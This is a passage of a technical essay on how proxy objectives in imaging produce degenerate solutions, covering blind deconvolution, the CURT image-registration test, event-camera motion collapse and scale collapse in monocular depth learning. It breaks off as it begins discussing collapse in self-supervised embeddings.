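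A correct prior can fail because the single most probable outcome can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although almost every actual sequence contains about 40 tails. Similarly, the most probable image under a gradient prior is completely flat, while typical draws are full of texture. A search for the most probable image therefore moves away from typical images towards flat ones, and blurring is an easy way to make an image flatter.

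### Averaging over all possible images

The remedy that Levin and colleagues recommend is to estimate only the kernel, and to score each kernel by the total probability of all the images that could go with it:

p(k | y) = ∫ p(x, k | y) dx

Once the program has the best kernel, it recovers the image with an ordinary deblurring method.

This changes the result because blur destroys information. In the repeating pattern 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, any three neighbours add up to 0, so the three-pixel blur erases it. Adding any multiple of the pattern to the sharp image leaves the blurred photograph unchanged, so many images fit the photograph under that kernel. Under the no-blur kernel, only the photograph itself fits (or, with noise, images very close to it). The integral sums over all the images that fit, which gives the true kernel an advantage that a search for the single best pair of image and kernel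 ignores.

Levin and colleagues prove that maximizing the integral recovers the true kernel when the image is large enough. A larger photograph has more unknown pixels but no more unknown kernel weights. The test images have 65,025 pixels, while a kernel 25 pixels across has at most 625 weights.

Levin and colleagues checked this on 1,000 strips of ten pixels from a natural image, short enough to calculate the integral exactly. They blurred the strips with a box five pixels wide and scored boxes of width one to seven. Width one, which is no blur, scored best under the joint search, and width five scored best under the integral. Width five also scored best under the integral with a = 2, an exponent so poorly suited to photographs that even a blurred edge gets a lower penalty than a sharp one (0.33 against 1). They conclude that how a program uses the penalty matters more than the penalty itself.

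Nobody can calculate the integral for a realistic prior on whole photographs, so programs approximate it. The best performer on the 32 photographs was an approximate averaging method that Fergus and colleagues published in 2006, after their attempts at joint search returned either the blurred photograph or a two-tone picture. The method's error ratio on the example photograph was 1.7. Averaging with a = 2 scored 18.6 on the same photograph, worse than the joint search, so the success on short strips does not extend to every real kernel.

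Levin, Weiss and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Marginal Likelihood Optimization in Blind Deconvolution*, presented a method that differs from the joint search in only one step. Both methods alternate between finding the image for a given kernel and the kernel for a given image, but theirs also accounts for how uncertain each pixel of the estimated image is when it finds the kernel. If the program ignores this uncertainty, it becomes the joint search again and fails in the same way.

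In their simplified version, which treats the pixels' uncertainties as unrelated, the extra term amounts to a penalty on the sum of the squared kernel weights. That sum is 1 for the no-blur kernel and only 1/3 for the three-pixel box, so the term penalizes the trivial solution most.

### An algorithm that works by not minimising its objective

Some joint methods had worked all along. In 1998 Chan and Wong published one that uses total variation, which is the gradient penalty with a = 1, and it finds good kernels even when it starts from the no-blur solution. Under its stated objective, it should never leave that solution, because Perrone and Favaro prove that at any exponent of 1 or more, the true image never has a lower penalty than the blurred one. A blurred image is an average of shifted copies of the sharp image, and averaging cannot increase the total size of the gradients.

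They traced the success to a shortcut in the code. An exact program would find the best kernel among those whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Chan and Wong's program, like many later ones, instead finds the best kernel with no restrictions, sets negative weights to 0, and then divides the weights by their sum.

A small example shows why the order matters. The true signal is an edge from −3 to 3, and a three-pixel blur turns it into −3, −3, −1, 1, 3, 3. The program initially assumes there is no blur and looks for an image that is close to the blurred signal and has low total variation. With the right weight on the total-variation penalty, it gets −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, which is a sharp edge at a third of the correct height. It then looks for the kernel that best turns this edge back into the blurred signal.

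- If the weights must add up to 1, no kernel can restore the lost height. The no-blur kernel at least matches the two middle pixels exactly, while the true blur would make them −1/3 and 1/3. The exact program therefore stays at no blur.
- If the weights are free, the kernel 1, 1, 1 reproduces the signal perfectly. Dividing by the sum gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, which is the true blur.

Perrone and Favaro prove that this happens in two steps for simple edges and three-pixel blurs, provided that a suitable weight exists. When they plotted the stated objective along the kernel's path, its value rose and then fell, which would not happen if the program were minimising it. On the 32 test photographs, their simple version performed about as well as the leading averaging methods. It starts with a large weight w, which is needed to escape the no-blur solution, and reduces it step by step because a large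 weight makes photographs look like cartoons.

This method can still represent the no-blur solution, which still scores better than the true one. It avoids that solution only because of the path its search takes, so changing the code to enforce the constraints properly would break the method.

### Penalties that give the sharp image the better score

Wipf and Zhang (2013), in *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution*, disagree with Levin and colleagues about why averaging works. The proof about large images applies to the exact integral, but practical programs approximate it by treating pixels as independent. Wipf and Zhang argue that this approximation is too crude for the proof to explain the results. They show that the approximate method is itself a joint search over image and kernel, with an unusual penalty that links the image, the kernel and the noise level. They attribute its advantage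 to mostly avoiding poor local minima, where no small change improves the solution but a better one exists elsewhere.

They also argue that a prior should separate sharp images from blurred ones, and need not resemble the statistics of photographs. This criterion favours very low exponents. In the table above, one edge does not offset even one line at an exponent of a = 0.5, but offsets eight at a = 0.1. According to Perrone and Favaro's summary of the theory, exponents of 0.5 or less can favour sharp images, though at exactly 0.5 the photographs of Levin and colleagues still scored better when blurred. Krishnan and colleagues accept that very small exponents may favour sharp images, but warn that the resulting scores are numerically unstable.

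A low exponent helps little with faint texture. At a = 0.1, about 26 alternating differences of 0.01 outweigh a full edge, compared with 18 at a = 0.5. Cho and Lee (2016), in *Convergence Analysis of MAP based Blur Kernel Estimation*, point out that the comparison need not include the texture. Levin and colleagues compared the penalty of the true photograph with that of its blurred copy, but a program that minimises the full objective returns neither of them. For each kernel, it finds the image that minimises the objective. If w is large enough, that image has no texture, only flat areas and a few edges, and edges have a lower penalty when sharp than when blurred.

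With a = 0.1 and w = 0.0005, Cho and Lee calculated a total cost of 51.89 for the true kernel on one photograph and 74.70 for no blur. Their method can only overstate the true kernel's cost, and the no-blur figure is exact, so the true kernel's advantage is real. With a suitable weight, the true kernel also had a lower cost than no blur for most of the 32 photographs and most of 640 artificially blurred ones from another group. If the weight is far too small, texture returns and kernels near no blur have the lowest cost. If it is too large, every image becomes flat and all kernels have similar costs. Photographs with few edges failed at almost every setting. Cho and Lee chose their preferred weight, 0.00064, by counting how often the true kernel beat no blur, which requires photographs with known blurs.

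Other methods remove texture directly. Some filter the estimated image to suppress small gradients and strengthen large ones before estimating the kernel. Krishnan and colleagues prove that accurate gradients in one part of the image can be enough to recover the kernel, if that part is varied enough. They also find that the best methods they examined all penalise the squared kernel weights and work from a small, coarse copy of the photograph up to the full size, starting from a slight blur instead of none. Perrone and Favaro think kernel penalties have contributed only marginally so far, since some successful programs don't use them.

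### Neural networks as image priors

Even a much better model of photographs may not remove the need for these precautions. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can also be used to calculate how probable a given picture is. Nguyen, Pauwels and Weiss (2025), in *How Diffusion Prior Landscapes Shape the Posterior in Blind Deconvolution*, did this for models trained on faces, animals and everyday objects. They took 100 images at a time from a model's training data and applied four kinds of blur at increasing strength. The models assigned higher probability to the images as the blur increased.

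In slides on the same work, Weiss (2025) gives a short theorem showing that if blurring never raises the penalty, a no-blur solution is always among the best. Any candidate image and kernel can be replaced by the image blurred with that kernel, paired with a no-blur kernel. The new pair predicts the same photograph, so the data-fidelity term is unchanged, and the penalty is no higher. The image in the no-blur solution is the original photograph with some noise removed. Weiss attributes the models' behaviour to their training, because a network that learns to remove noise learns to return the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and this average is blurry.

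Nguyen and colleagues still found a use for these models. Realistic sharp images lie near local minima of the learned penalty, and with a suitable description of the kernel, these minima are also local minima of the full objective. Gradient descent will settle at one if it starts close enough, so they propose a starting procedure that keeps the search away from the no-blur solution. Like Chan and Wong's algorithm, this controls where the search goes, but a blurred photograph still has the best score.

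## A useless image-alignment program that beat the real ones

Nonrigid image registration matches each point in one image to the point in another that shows the same thing, when shifting and rotating the whole image can't line the two up. Brains fold differently from person to person, so researchers who compare scans of different people have to stretch and squeeze one scan to fit another. Doctors also use registration to follow one patient's brain over time and to plan operations.

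A registration program takes a fixed image F and a moving image M and returns a transformation T. For each position x in the fixed image, T(x) is the position in the moving image that the program matches with it. Filling each position x with the brightness M(T(x)) gives a rebuilt image, which should resemble the fixed one. But the resemblance is a by-product, as Rohlfing and Avants (2012) stress in *"Nonparametric Local Smoothing" is not image registration*, since anyone who wanted a picture that looks like the fixed image already has one. The goal is a transformation close to the true one, T*, so the error to minimise is

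‖T − T*‖

Nobody knows T* for scans of two real people, and the images do not determine it, because many transformations produce the same rebuilt image. *Solving the where problem and quantifying geometric variation in neuroanatomy* points out that sliding points along a line of equal brightness leaves the image unchanged. Experts can mark matching landmarks by hand, but only a few dozen in a scan with millions of voxels.

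### Scores that stand in for the true error

Researchers therefore use surrogate scores in place of the true error. One is image similarity, which compares the rebuilt image with the fixed one, for example by average squared difference or correlation.

Tissue overlap needs a map of each brain that marks every voxel as grey matter, white matter or fluid. The program carries the moving brain's map through T and compares it with the fixed brain's map. If A and B are the sets of voxels that the two maps assign to one tissue, the Jaccard index is

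J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two regions of 10 voxels that share 8 have an index of 8/12, or 0.67. Many recent papers use the related Dice score, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 0.8 for the same regions. Tissue overlap is still a proxy because the labels it uses identify the tissue at each point, not the matching point in the other brain.

Inverse consistency requires two registrations, one from the first image to the second and one back. A point mapped through both should return to where it started, and the inverse consistency error is the average distance by which points miss. A trivial solution is a program that never moves anything, which has an error of zero.

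### Matching pixels by brightness rank

*Image Similarity and Tissue Overlaps as Surrogates for Image Registration Accuracy* (Rohlfing, 2011) tested these scores with the Completely Useless Registration Tool (CURT), a program Rohlfing designed to fail. CURT sorts the pixels of each image from darkest to brightest and matches them by rank, ignoring where they are in the image.

Suppose the fixed image has three pixels, 10, 20, 30, and the moving image has 31, 9, 22. In order of brightness, the moving pixels are 9, 22, 31, which come from positions 2, 3 and 1. CURT matches them with positions 1, 2 and 3 in the fixed image, so the rebuilt image is 9, 22, 31. The sum of squared differences from the fixed image falls from 626 to 6, and the correlation rises from −0.41 to 0.99. But the matched positions are meaningless, and if the two images show the same object in the same place, every match is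 wrong.

No other one-to-one matching of these pixels has a smaller total squared difference. If a matching pairs the brighter of two fixed pixels with the darker of two moving pixels, swapping the partners never increases the total, and repeated swaps lead to the sorted order. CURT also gets a perfect inverse consistency score if it breaks ties between equally bright pixels the same way in both directions. Exchanging the images' roles then gives exactly the reverse matches, so every pixel returns to its starting point.

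Rohlfing took 18 brain scans and registered each to each of the other 17, for 306 registrations per method. He compared CURT with two established methods. SyN, part of the widely used software package ANTs, looks for a smooth, reversible transformation that makes the images correlate. Free-form deformation moves the points of a coarse grid and bends the image smoothly between them.

CURT beat both methods on all three image similarity measures Rohlfing used. It also beat them on tissue overlap, except for grey matter, where it tied with SyN. But CURT had almost no overlap on small anatomical regions. Rohlfing also found that an expert inspecting the aligned images could miss the failure, because the rebuilt scan looks like the fixed scan. He identified 19 published papers that had relied on image similarity or tissue overlap scores as evidence of accuracy.

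### Why small regions exposed the failure

Tissue overlap failed as a check because brightness largely determines tissue type in these scans. A program that matches voxels by brightness also matches white matter with white matter, regardless of where the voxels are in the brain. The tissue maps add little to what image similarity already measures, so combining the two scores doesn't help much.

A small region such as the hippocampus is about as bright as much other grey matter, so brightness rank cannot locate it. Suppose grey matter fills 600,000 voxels in each brain and one region fills 3,000 of them. If CURT in effect matches grey voxels at random, each voxel of the region has a 1 in 200 chance of landing in the same region of the other brain. About 15 will, giving a Jaccard index of 15/5,985, or 0.0025.

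Small regions also reveal ordinary misalignment better than large ones. A box 100 mm long that is shifted 7 mm along its length still overlaps its correct position by 93 per cent of its volume, but a box 20 mm long overlaps by only 65 per cent. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) cites almost the same figures for real anatomy. When an image was about 7 mm out of alignment, the whole liver still had a Dice score of 0.92, while the score for blood vessels and other thin structures fell to 0.65. Shape also matters, since rotating a long bone about its own axis barely changes its overlap.

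This protection works only if the program has no access to the region maps. With the maps, a modified CURT could sort the voxels separately within each region and get almost perfect overlap there too, while still scrambling the positions inside each region.

### Smoothness and the methods already in use

CURT sends neighbouring pixels to opposite ends of the image, which real registration programs do not allow. A smoothness constraint makes CURT's solution unreachable, just as requiring smooth fields keeps shading correction from producing a blank image. One could therefore object that CURT's success is weak evidence about methods with such a constraint.

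Rohlfing and Avants replied that similarity can mislead even when the transformation is well constrained. Suppose both images contain the stripes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Shifting one image by two pixels is a smooth transformation and makes the overlapping stripes agree exactly, but it matches each stripe with the next one of the same value. Better similarity reliably means better alignment only when the program starts close enough to the correct alignment, within the "capture range". Rohlfing and Avants added that the correct alignment is often only a local optimum, as the sharp image was for the diffusion models in the previous section.

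This reply shows that similarity can mislead even when a method has a smoothness constraint. Neither the reply nor CURT, which is an extreme case, shows how often that happens.

Rohlfing concludes that image similarity and tissue overlap, alone or together, do not establish that a registration is accurate, so authors should not report them as if they did. The registrations in the 19 papers may still have been accurate. SyN and free-form deformation did far better than CURT on small regions, so they were finding real correspondences.

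### A published method that lost to sorting

Rohlfing and Avants then applied the test to a method proposed in earnest, Nonparametric Local Smoothing, which Xing and Qiu had published in a leading computer science journal in 2011. Xing and Qiu described the goal of registration as making the transformed moving image as close as possible to the fixed one, and they judged their results by image similarity alone. Rohlfing and Avants obtained the same four pairs of images, ran CURT on them, and used the published scores for Xing and Qiu's method.

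| Image pair | Residual difference, published method | Residual difference, CURT | Correlation, published method | Correlation, CURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 10.929 | 0.000 | 0.745 | 0.962 |
| Bird | 7.434 | 0.213 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| Satellite | 18.782 | 9.416 | 0.951 | 0.999 |
| Brain scan | 2.976 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

CURT also won on the paper's remaining measure, the entropy of the difference between the images, for all four pairs. One entry looks wrong, because under the usual definition the ball's residual of zero should give a correlation of 1, but correcting it would only widen CURT's lead.

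SyN also loses to CURT on similarity, so losing to CURT does not prove that a method is bad. The stronger evidence comes from the ball images, for which Rohlfing and Avants could reconstruct the true transformation. Someone had made the moving image by copying a 156-by-196-pixel area of the fixed image and pasting it 50 pixels to the right. The correct displacement was therefore 50 pixels in one part of the picture and 0 in another, and some pixels were ambiguous or had no match.

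The published method computed quite different displacements. The border between moved and unmoved pixels was curved and far from its true position, and pixels with zero displacement were scattered even inside the ball. The rebuilt image and the difference image in the original paper did not show which displacements were correct.

Rohlfing and Avants explain that the method works only if each brightness, or each small patch of texture, occurs in a single place. If that were true of real images, CURT would find correct matches too. They examined the displacements for only one of the four pairs, which is weak support for their verdict of "complete and utter failure" but enough to show that the published scores were not evidence of success.

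### Landmarks, folds and hidden maps

Some recent evaluations follow Rohlfing's advice closely. *Beyond the LUMIR challenge* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in registering brain scans that supplied 3,384 unlabelled scans for training. The teams' programs still used image similarity as a training or optimisation target, but the organisers judged them by overlap on 133 small regions and by the distance between matching landmarks, with 32 landmarks on each of 130 test scans. The organisers kept nearly all the region maps private, because programs that train on such maps can raise overlap while making the transformation less plausible.

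They also measured folding, where a transformation turns part of the image inside out. CURT does this constantly. In the three-pixel example, fixed positions 1, 2, 3 go to moving positions 2, 3, 1, so the direction reverses after the second pixel.

The organisers included a null baseline that leaves every scan undeformed. The table compares it with four of the 21 real methods. The overall rank combines region overlap, the distance between region boundaries and landmark error.

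| Method | Overall rank | Region overlap (Dice) | Landmark error | Folded volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honkamj | 1 | 0.785 | 3.09 mm | 0.003% |
| deedsBCV | 19 | 0.696 | 3.10 mm | 0.0002% |
| SyN | 20 | 0.703 | 3.48 mm | 0% |
| VoxelMorph | 21 | 0.714 | 3.53 mm | 1.22% |
| No deformation | 22 | 0.555 | 4.38 mm | 0% |

Leaving an image unchanged gives a perfect folding score, so a smooth transformation is not evidence of an accurate one. Inverse consistency, which measures how close points come to their starting positions after being mapped forward and back, is no better a guide to accuracy. On other sets of brain scans, SynthMorph ranked 17th but returned points to within 0.05 mm of where they started, while next-gen-nn ranked 5th and missed by 0.89 mm.

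Even overlap on small regions is not enough to judge a method. deedsBCV had the lowest overlap of the 21 methods but the third-smallest landmark error. Within each method, the correlation between overlap and landmark error was weak, ranging from −0.05 to −0.35 (a perfect inverse relationship would give −1). Chen and colleagues caution that their landmarks are sparse and do not correspond to the labelled regions, which may partly explain the weak correlation. *OncoReg* (2025), a competition in registering scans of cancer patients, found a stronger rank correlation of −0.52 and likewise concluded that evaluators should consider both measures.

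The checks researchers use depend partly on which annotations exist. *Deformable Medical Image Registration with KAN-based Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) reports landmark error for lungs, overlap and boundary distance for brains and hearts, and the share of folded voxels for all three. *Domain-Shift Immunity in Deep Deformable Registration via Local Feature Representations* (2025) falls back on image similarity because ordinary photographs usually lack region maps and landmarks. *Interpretable Unsupervised Deformable Image Registration via Confidence-bound Multi-Hop Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses landmark error as its main measure where landmarks exist, but still counts a higher correlation between images as better registration.

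Similarity is especially weak evidence when a program has optimised it. *Tools and recommendations for commissioning and quality assurance of deformable image registration*, written for radiotherapy, warns that scoring a program with a measure from its own objective gives biased results. It still recommends similarity maps to aid visual inspection, because areas of low similarity show where to look more closely.

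Rodrigo González, Bates and colleagues (2026) present a case of this bias in *Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms*. Their program refines a registration in repeated steps and stops as soon as a step increases the squared difference between the images. They report that adding it to three existing programs cut this difference by 27 to 37 per cent. The stopping rule made some reduction almost certain, whether or not the correspondences improved. Their better evidence comes from heart scans, where refinement also reduced the error in estimating how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

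*Reliability-Aware CT-MRI Registration* (2026) notes that a registration stuck at a plausible but wrong answer would still score well on similarity. It discusses inverse consistency as a further check, which needs no extra data and can catch a program that gives conflicting answers in the two directions. CURT would pass this check.

Landmarks come closest to measuring the true error, but they depend on people placing them accurately. In *MGRegBench* (2025), a set of test images for registering breast X-rays, two annotators marked the fixed images. The error is the average distance from one annotator's transformed landmarks to both annotators' landmarks on the fixed image, so it includes disagreement between the annotators. For microscope slides of tissue, *A high-precision hierarchical registration approach for stain- and scanner-independent colocalization* argues that landmarks would need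 to be accurate to a fraction of a pixel to test its method. At that scale, cell edges are too blurred for anyone to mark them accurately.

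## Motion and depth estimated from unlabelled camera data

Each pixel in an event camera, which has no shutter, independently reports an event whenever its brightness, on a logarithmic scale, has risen or fallen by a set amount. An event consists of the pixel's position, a time accurate to about a microsecond, and a sign for brighter or darker. The data are therefore mostly the trails that moving edges leave as they cross the sensor, rather than pictures.

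Engineers use these cameras to measure optical flow, the speed and direction in which each part of the scene moves across the image. Finding the true flow requires extra equipment. In two standard datasets, MVSEC and DSEC, the ground truth is calculated from the camera's movement and from distances measured by a laser scanner. It has gaps where the laser does not reach, and it is wrong for objects that move on their own, such as other cars.

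### Sharpness as a sign of the right motion

Contrast maximisation estimates motion without ground truth. A program tries a candidate motion, moves every event along it to a common reference time, and counts how many events land on each pixel. If the motion is right, the events from one edge land together and the image of counts is sharp. The program scores each candidate by the variance of the counts and keeps the one with the highest score.

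Suppose a row has 41 pixels, numbered −20 to 20. Between time 0 and time 1, one edge moves from pixel 5 to pixel 7 and another moves from −10 to −8. Each edge produces one event at each time. If the events are left in place, they occupy four different pixels, and the variance of the event counts per pixel is 4/41 − (4/41)², or 0.088. Moving the two later events back by two pixels puts two events at pixel 5 and two at pixel −10, which raises the variance to 0.186.

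No other sideways speed can beat this, because none can put more than two events on the same pixel. A sideways shift moves all events from the same time by the same amount, so the two events at time 0 stay 15 pixels apart at any guessed speed, as do the two at time 1.

### A zoom that sends every event to the centre

When a car drives forward, the scene expands from the middle of the image. The simplest model of this has one parameter, h:

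x′ = (1 − t h) x

Here x is an event's position relative to the image centre and t is its time, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A positive h moves events inwards. At h = 1, every event with t = 1 moves to the centre.

Suppose that four events all occur at time 1, at pixels −20, −10, 10 and 20. An edge cannot be in two places at once, so the events come from four different edges and the correct motion must keep them apart. At h = 0 the variance is 0.088. At h = 1 all four events land on pixel 0 and the variance is 0.381, about twice the variance for the correct motion in the sideways example.

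Researchers call this event collapse. Shiba, Aoki and Gallego (2022) showed in *Event Collapse in Contrast Maximization Frameworks* that the one-parameter zoom is enough to cause it, though many had expected it only in models with many parameters. They fitted the zoom to 3.2 million events from ten seconds of forward driving in MVSEC. They measured relative sharpness, the variance divided by that of the unmoved events, so assuming no motion scores exactly 1. The true motion scored 1.05 and the best-scoring zoom scored 1.90. That zoom had an average flow error of 89 pixels in an image 346 pixels wide, while assuming no motion would have given an average error of less than 5 pixels.

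The score also has a local maximum near the correct zoom, and a search that starts close enough will stop there. Shiba and colleagues' program found the collapsed solution because it sampled the whole range of h.

### Penalties on contraction

Their remedy is to penalise motions that squeeze events together, and they derive two penalties from the zoom formula.

One uses divergence, which measures whether paths spread out or converge. Differentiating the zoom with respect to time gives an event at (x, y) the velocity (−hx, −hy). The divergence is the rate at which the horizontal velocity changes with x plus the rate at which the vertical velocity changes with y, which is −h − h = −2h. A negative value means the paths converge. A sideways shift has the same velocity everywhere, so its divergence is 0 and it incurs no penalty.

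The area penalty is based on how the area of a small square changes along the paths. The zoom multiplies each side by 1 − th, and therefore the area by (1 − th)². For an event at t = 1, the area shrinks to a quarter of its original value at h = 0.5 and to zero at h = 1. A sideways shift leaves the area unchanged.

The program averages these values over the events that land on each pixel. It penalises only pixels where the divergence is below −0.2 or the area factor is below 0.8, so slight contractions are not penalised. In the four-event example, a simple penalty of 0.2 × 2h would be enough, because at h = 1 it equals 0.4, more than the 0.293 that collapse adds to the variance.

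An older remedy, whitening, rescales the events after each guess to keep their overall spread the same. This would work if all events shrank by the same factor. It probably failed because the zoom gathers the events of time 1 at the centre but leaves those of time 0 in place. For example, two more events at time 0, at positions −15 and 15, would keep the overall spread wide, and no rescaling can separate four events that share a pixel.

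Shiba and colleagues compared the remedies on the MVSEC driving data, using the one-parameter zoom:

| Motion | Relative sharpness | Average error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| True flow | 1.05 | 0 |
| No motion | 1.00 | 4.85 |
| Zoom, no penalty | 1.90 | 89.34 |
| Zoom, whitening | 1.90 | 89.58 |
| Zoom, divergence penalty | 1.12 | 4.00 |
| Zoom, area penalty | 1.08 | 4.47 |
| Zoom, both penalties | 1.20 | 3.30 |

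The penalties prevent collapse, but they do not make sharpness a reliable guide to the true motion. All the fitted motions in the table score higher than the true flow. Shiba and colleagues also tried a four-parameter model that combines shifting, rotation and zoom. Every penalised version had a larger error than assuming no motion, at 5.1 to 8.1 pixels against 4.85 on MVSEC and 10 to 15 against 5.84 on DSEC. The researchers attribute the large errors to models with too few parameters for a real scene. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model can represent zero motion, which had a smaller error. The program settled on other motions because they gave sharper images.

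The right weight for a penalty also depends on the data. The researchers gave the divergence penalty a weight of 2 on MVSEC and 50 on DSEC. They warn that too large a weight outweighs the sharpness score and removes the correct solution as well as the degenerate ones.

Shiba, Aoki and Gallego (2022), in *A Fast Geometric Regularizer to Mitigate Event Collapse*, replaced both penalties with one that depends only on the motion. They add up the rate at which areas change, 2h/(1 − th), from time 0 to time 1, which gives

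R = −2 log |1 − h|

This is 0 for no motion, 1.4 at h = 0.5, 9.2 at h = 0.99 and infinite at h = 1. The program no longer calculates a penalty for every event, so it runs two to four times faster than with the earlier remedies. On MVSEC, the error fell to 3.17 pixels for the zoom and 4.36 for the four-parameter model, which now did better than assuming no motion. R keeps falling as h becomes more negative, so the formula rewards expansion without limit, and the search also needs a lower bound on h.

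### A separate motion for every pixel

Most scenes contain objects at different distances that move differently, so a program has to estimate a separate motion for each pixel. On a 640-by-480 sensor, that means more than 600,000 free parameters, which is enough to move almost any event to any position.

Shiba, Aoki and Gallego (2022), in *Secrets of Event-Based Optical Flow*, reduced this freedom by dividing the image into tiles, estimating one motion per tile and interpolating between the tiles. They also added a smoothness penalty, and they measured sharpness at the start, middle and end of the time window because a motion that crowds the events together at one time usually scatters them at another.

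Averaging the score over several times discourages collapse but does not rule it out. In the four-event example, the collapsed zoom scores 0.381 at time 0 and 0.088 at time 1, where the events have not moved. Its average, 0.234, still beats the correct motion's 0.088. Shiba and colleagues acknowledge that the flow can still collapse if the tiles are too small, or without a suitable penalty and starting point. They chose the weight on the smoothness penalty by comparing errors against ground truth, and the best weight for outdoor sequences was a tenth of the best weight for indoor ones.

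Their flow scored higher for sharpness than the ground truth on every sequence where they compared the two, by 1.63 to 1.04 on one DSEC sequence. They take this as evidence of faults in the ground truth. This is reasonable, since the laser-based flow is wrong for moving cars and their own images show crisp edges there. But collapsed motions also score above the truth. Scoring the true answer under the proxy is a useful check well beyond this problem, but it cannot show on its own whether the ground truth or the proxy is at fault.

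Other researchers had tried to avoid collapse by scoring event times instead of counts. Their method averages the times of the events on each pixel and minimises the sum of the squared averages. Two events at times 0 and 1 add 1 to the sum if they fall on separate pixels but 0.25 if they share one, so aligning events lowers the score. But events outside the image add nothing, so an empty image gets the lowest possible score, 0. When Shiba and colleagues tried this score on MVSEC, with and without normalisation, the best-scoring solutions moved most events out of the image and the errors exceeded 99 pixels.

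*EV-LayerSegNet* (2025), which trains a network to separate objects by their motion, divides the time score by the number of pixels that hold events. This reduces the gain from pushing a few late events out of view. But the formula adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, so a completely empty image still scores 0.

### Dense motion since 2023

Later methods mostly restrict the paths that events can follow. *Taming Contrast Maximization for Learning Sequential, Low-latency, Event-based Optical Flow* (2023) chains short motions so that paths can bend, and measures sharpness over several time spans. It reports the best accuracy of any contrast-based method at the time, behind only networks trained on ground truth.

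Hamann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Motion-prior Contrast Maximization for Dense Continuous-Time Motion Estimation*, gave each pixel a smooth curve to follow, penalised differences between neighbouring curves, and drew a new reference time at random for each training step. For long, curved motions, they started with a network trained on synthetic data with known motion and refined it on real event data by maximising sharpness. The refinement cut the average error on real recordings from 8.63 to 6.14 pixels. The same network trained on the true motion for those recordings reached 3.38 pixels.

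*E-MoFlow* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) represents the flow as a neural network that takes a position and a time. Such networks tend to produce smooth outputs, so the method adds no explicit smoothness penalty. It estimates the camera's movement along with the flow, and a geometric term penalises flow that does not fit that movement. The method suits scenes where only the camera moves.

In *From Contrast to Consistency*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced sharpness with a score that measures whether the aligned edges keep the same shape over short stretches of time. They found that training on this score from scratch was often unstable and prone to collapse, so they start with ground-truth flow labels, which are available only ten times a second, and gradually shift all the weight to the label-free score.

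Their comparison on DSEC includes E2FAI, which learns motion and brightness together from unlabelled events, and E-RAFT, an earlier network trained on ground truth.

| Method | Ground truth in training | Average error (pixels) | Relative sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba and colleagues (tiles) | No | 3.47 | 1.37 |
| Hamann and colleagues | No | 3.20 | 1.46 |
| E2FAI | No | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| E-RAFT | Yes | 0.79 | 1.33 |
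| Hu and colleagues | At first | 0.66 | 2.18 |

E-RAFT would rank last by sharpness, although its error is less than half that of any method trained without ground truth. Hu and colleagues nevertheless treat higher sharpness as a sign of more accurate motion between the labelled moments, where they have no ground truth. Adding their label-free terms raised sharpness from 2.04 to 2.18 but reduced the error at the labelled moments only from 0.672 to 0.663 pixels. Sharpness is therefore the only numerical evidence that motion between those moments improved, though a visual comparison of the paths supports it.

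### Depth from a single moving camera

A related problem arises when a network learns to judge distance from ordinary, unlabelled video. This learning is possible because nearby objects shift across the image more than distant ones when the camera moves. One network estimates each pixel's inverse depth d, which is 1 divided by its distance. Another estimates how the camera moved between frames. A program uses both estimates to rebuild one frame from another. The training score is the difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one, plus a penalty on unevenness in d.

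The rebuilt frame cannot reveal the scale of the scene. If a pixel has the position x in one frame, its position in the other depends on

R x + d T

where R is the camera's rotation and T its movement. Dividing every d by ten and multiplying T by ten leaves the result unchanged. A toy car filmed from close up can produce the same video as a real one filmed from further away with a larger camera movement.

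The smoothness penalty does depend on scale. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have inverse depths of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 (distances of 10, 10 and 5 metres) and the camera moves 1 metre. A common penalty is the size of the second difference, here 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. If the network instead predicts inverse depths of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 and a camera movement of 10 metres, the frames match equally well and the penalty falls to 0.01.

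Wang, Buenaposada and colleagues point out in *Learning Depth from Monocular Videos using Direct Methods* (2017) that this objective has no minimum, because shrinking the inverse depths always lowers it. When they trained a network this way, the average inverse depth fell with every pass through the data. Training broke down before the fifteenth pass, with predictions close to zero.

A wrong scale alone would not harm the error results, since Wang and colleagues rescale each prediction to match the median of the true depths before computing the error. But as the inverse depths get smaller, the smoothness term penalizes the same relative unevenness less, so the network makes more and more mistakes about the shape of the scene.

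Their remedy is to divide each inverse-depth map by its own mean before calculating the loss. Both maps in the example become 0.75, 0.75, 1.5, with a penalty of 0.75, so shrinking the values no longer lowers the penalty. A flat map still has a penalty of zero, and only the image-matching term penalises it.

Adding normalisation, with no other change to the network, reduced the average error from 21.3 to 15.5 per cent of the true distance and kept the scale stable. The test used 697 images from KITTI, a driving dataset with laser-measured distances. The 21.3 per cent figure comes from the tenth pass through the training data, before training without normalisation broke down. A method trained on pairs of images from two cameras had an error of 14.8 per cent. Such training avoids the scale problem because the distance between the cameras is known and the network cannot enlarge it.

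Dividing the inverse-depth map by its mean fixes the map's average but not the value in any one region. *Unsupervised Learning of Depth, Optical Flow and Pose with Occlusion* (2020) reports that, even with this normalisation, inverse depth approached zero late in training in areas with changing light or little texture. In a blank stretch of road, almost any depth reconstructs the frame equally well, so the matching term does little to stop the smoothness penalty from driving inverse depth down. The paper tests dividing by the map's largest value instead.

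## Learned representations that collapse to a constant

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled images. A program makes two altered copies of each image, called views, by cropping it at random and changing its colours. The network turns each view into an embedding, a vector of perhaps 2,048 numbers, and training adjusts the network until two views of the same image get similar vectors. Researchers hope the vectors will describe what the image shows, since the two views have that in common. The network can then learn tasks such as naming objects from far fewer labels than it would otherwise need.

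A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

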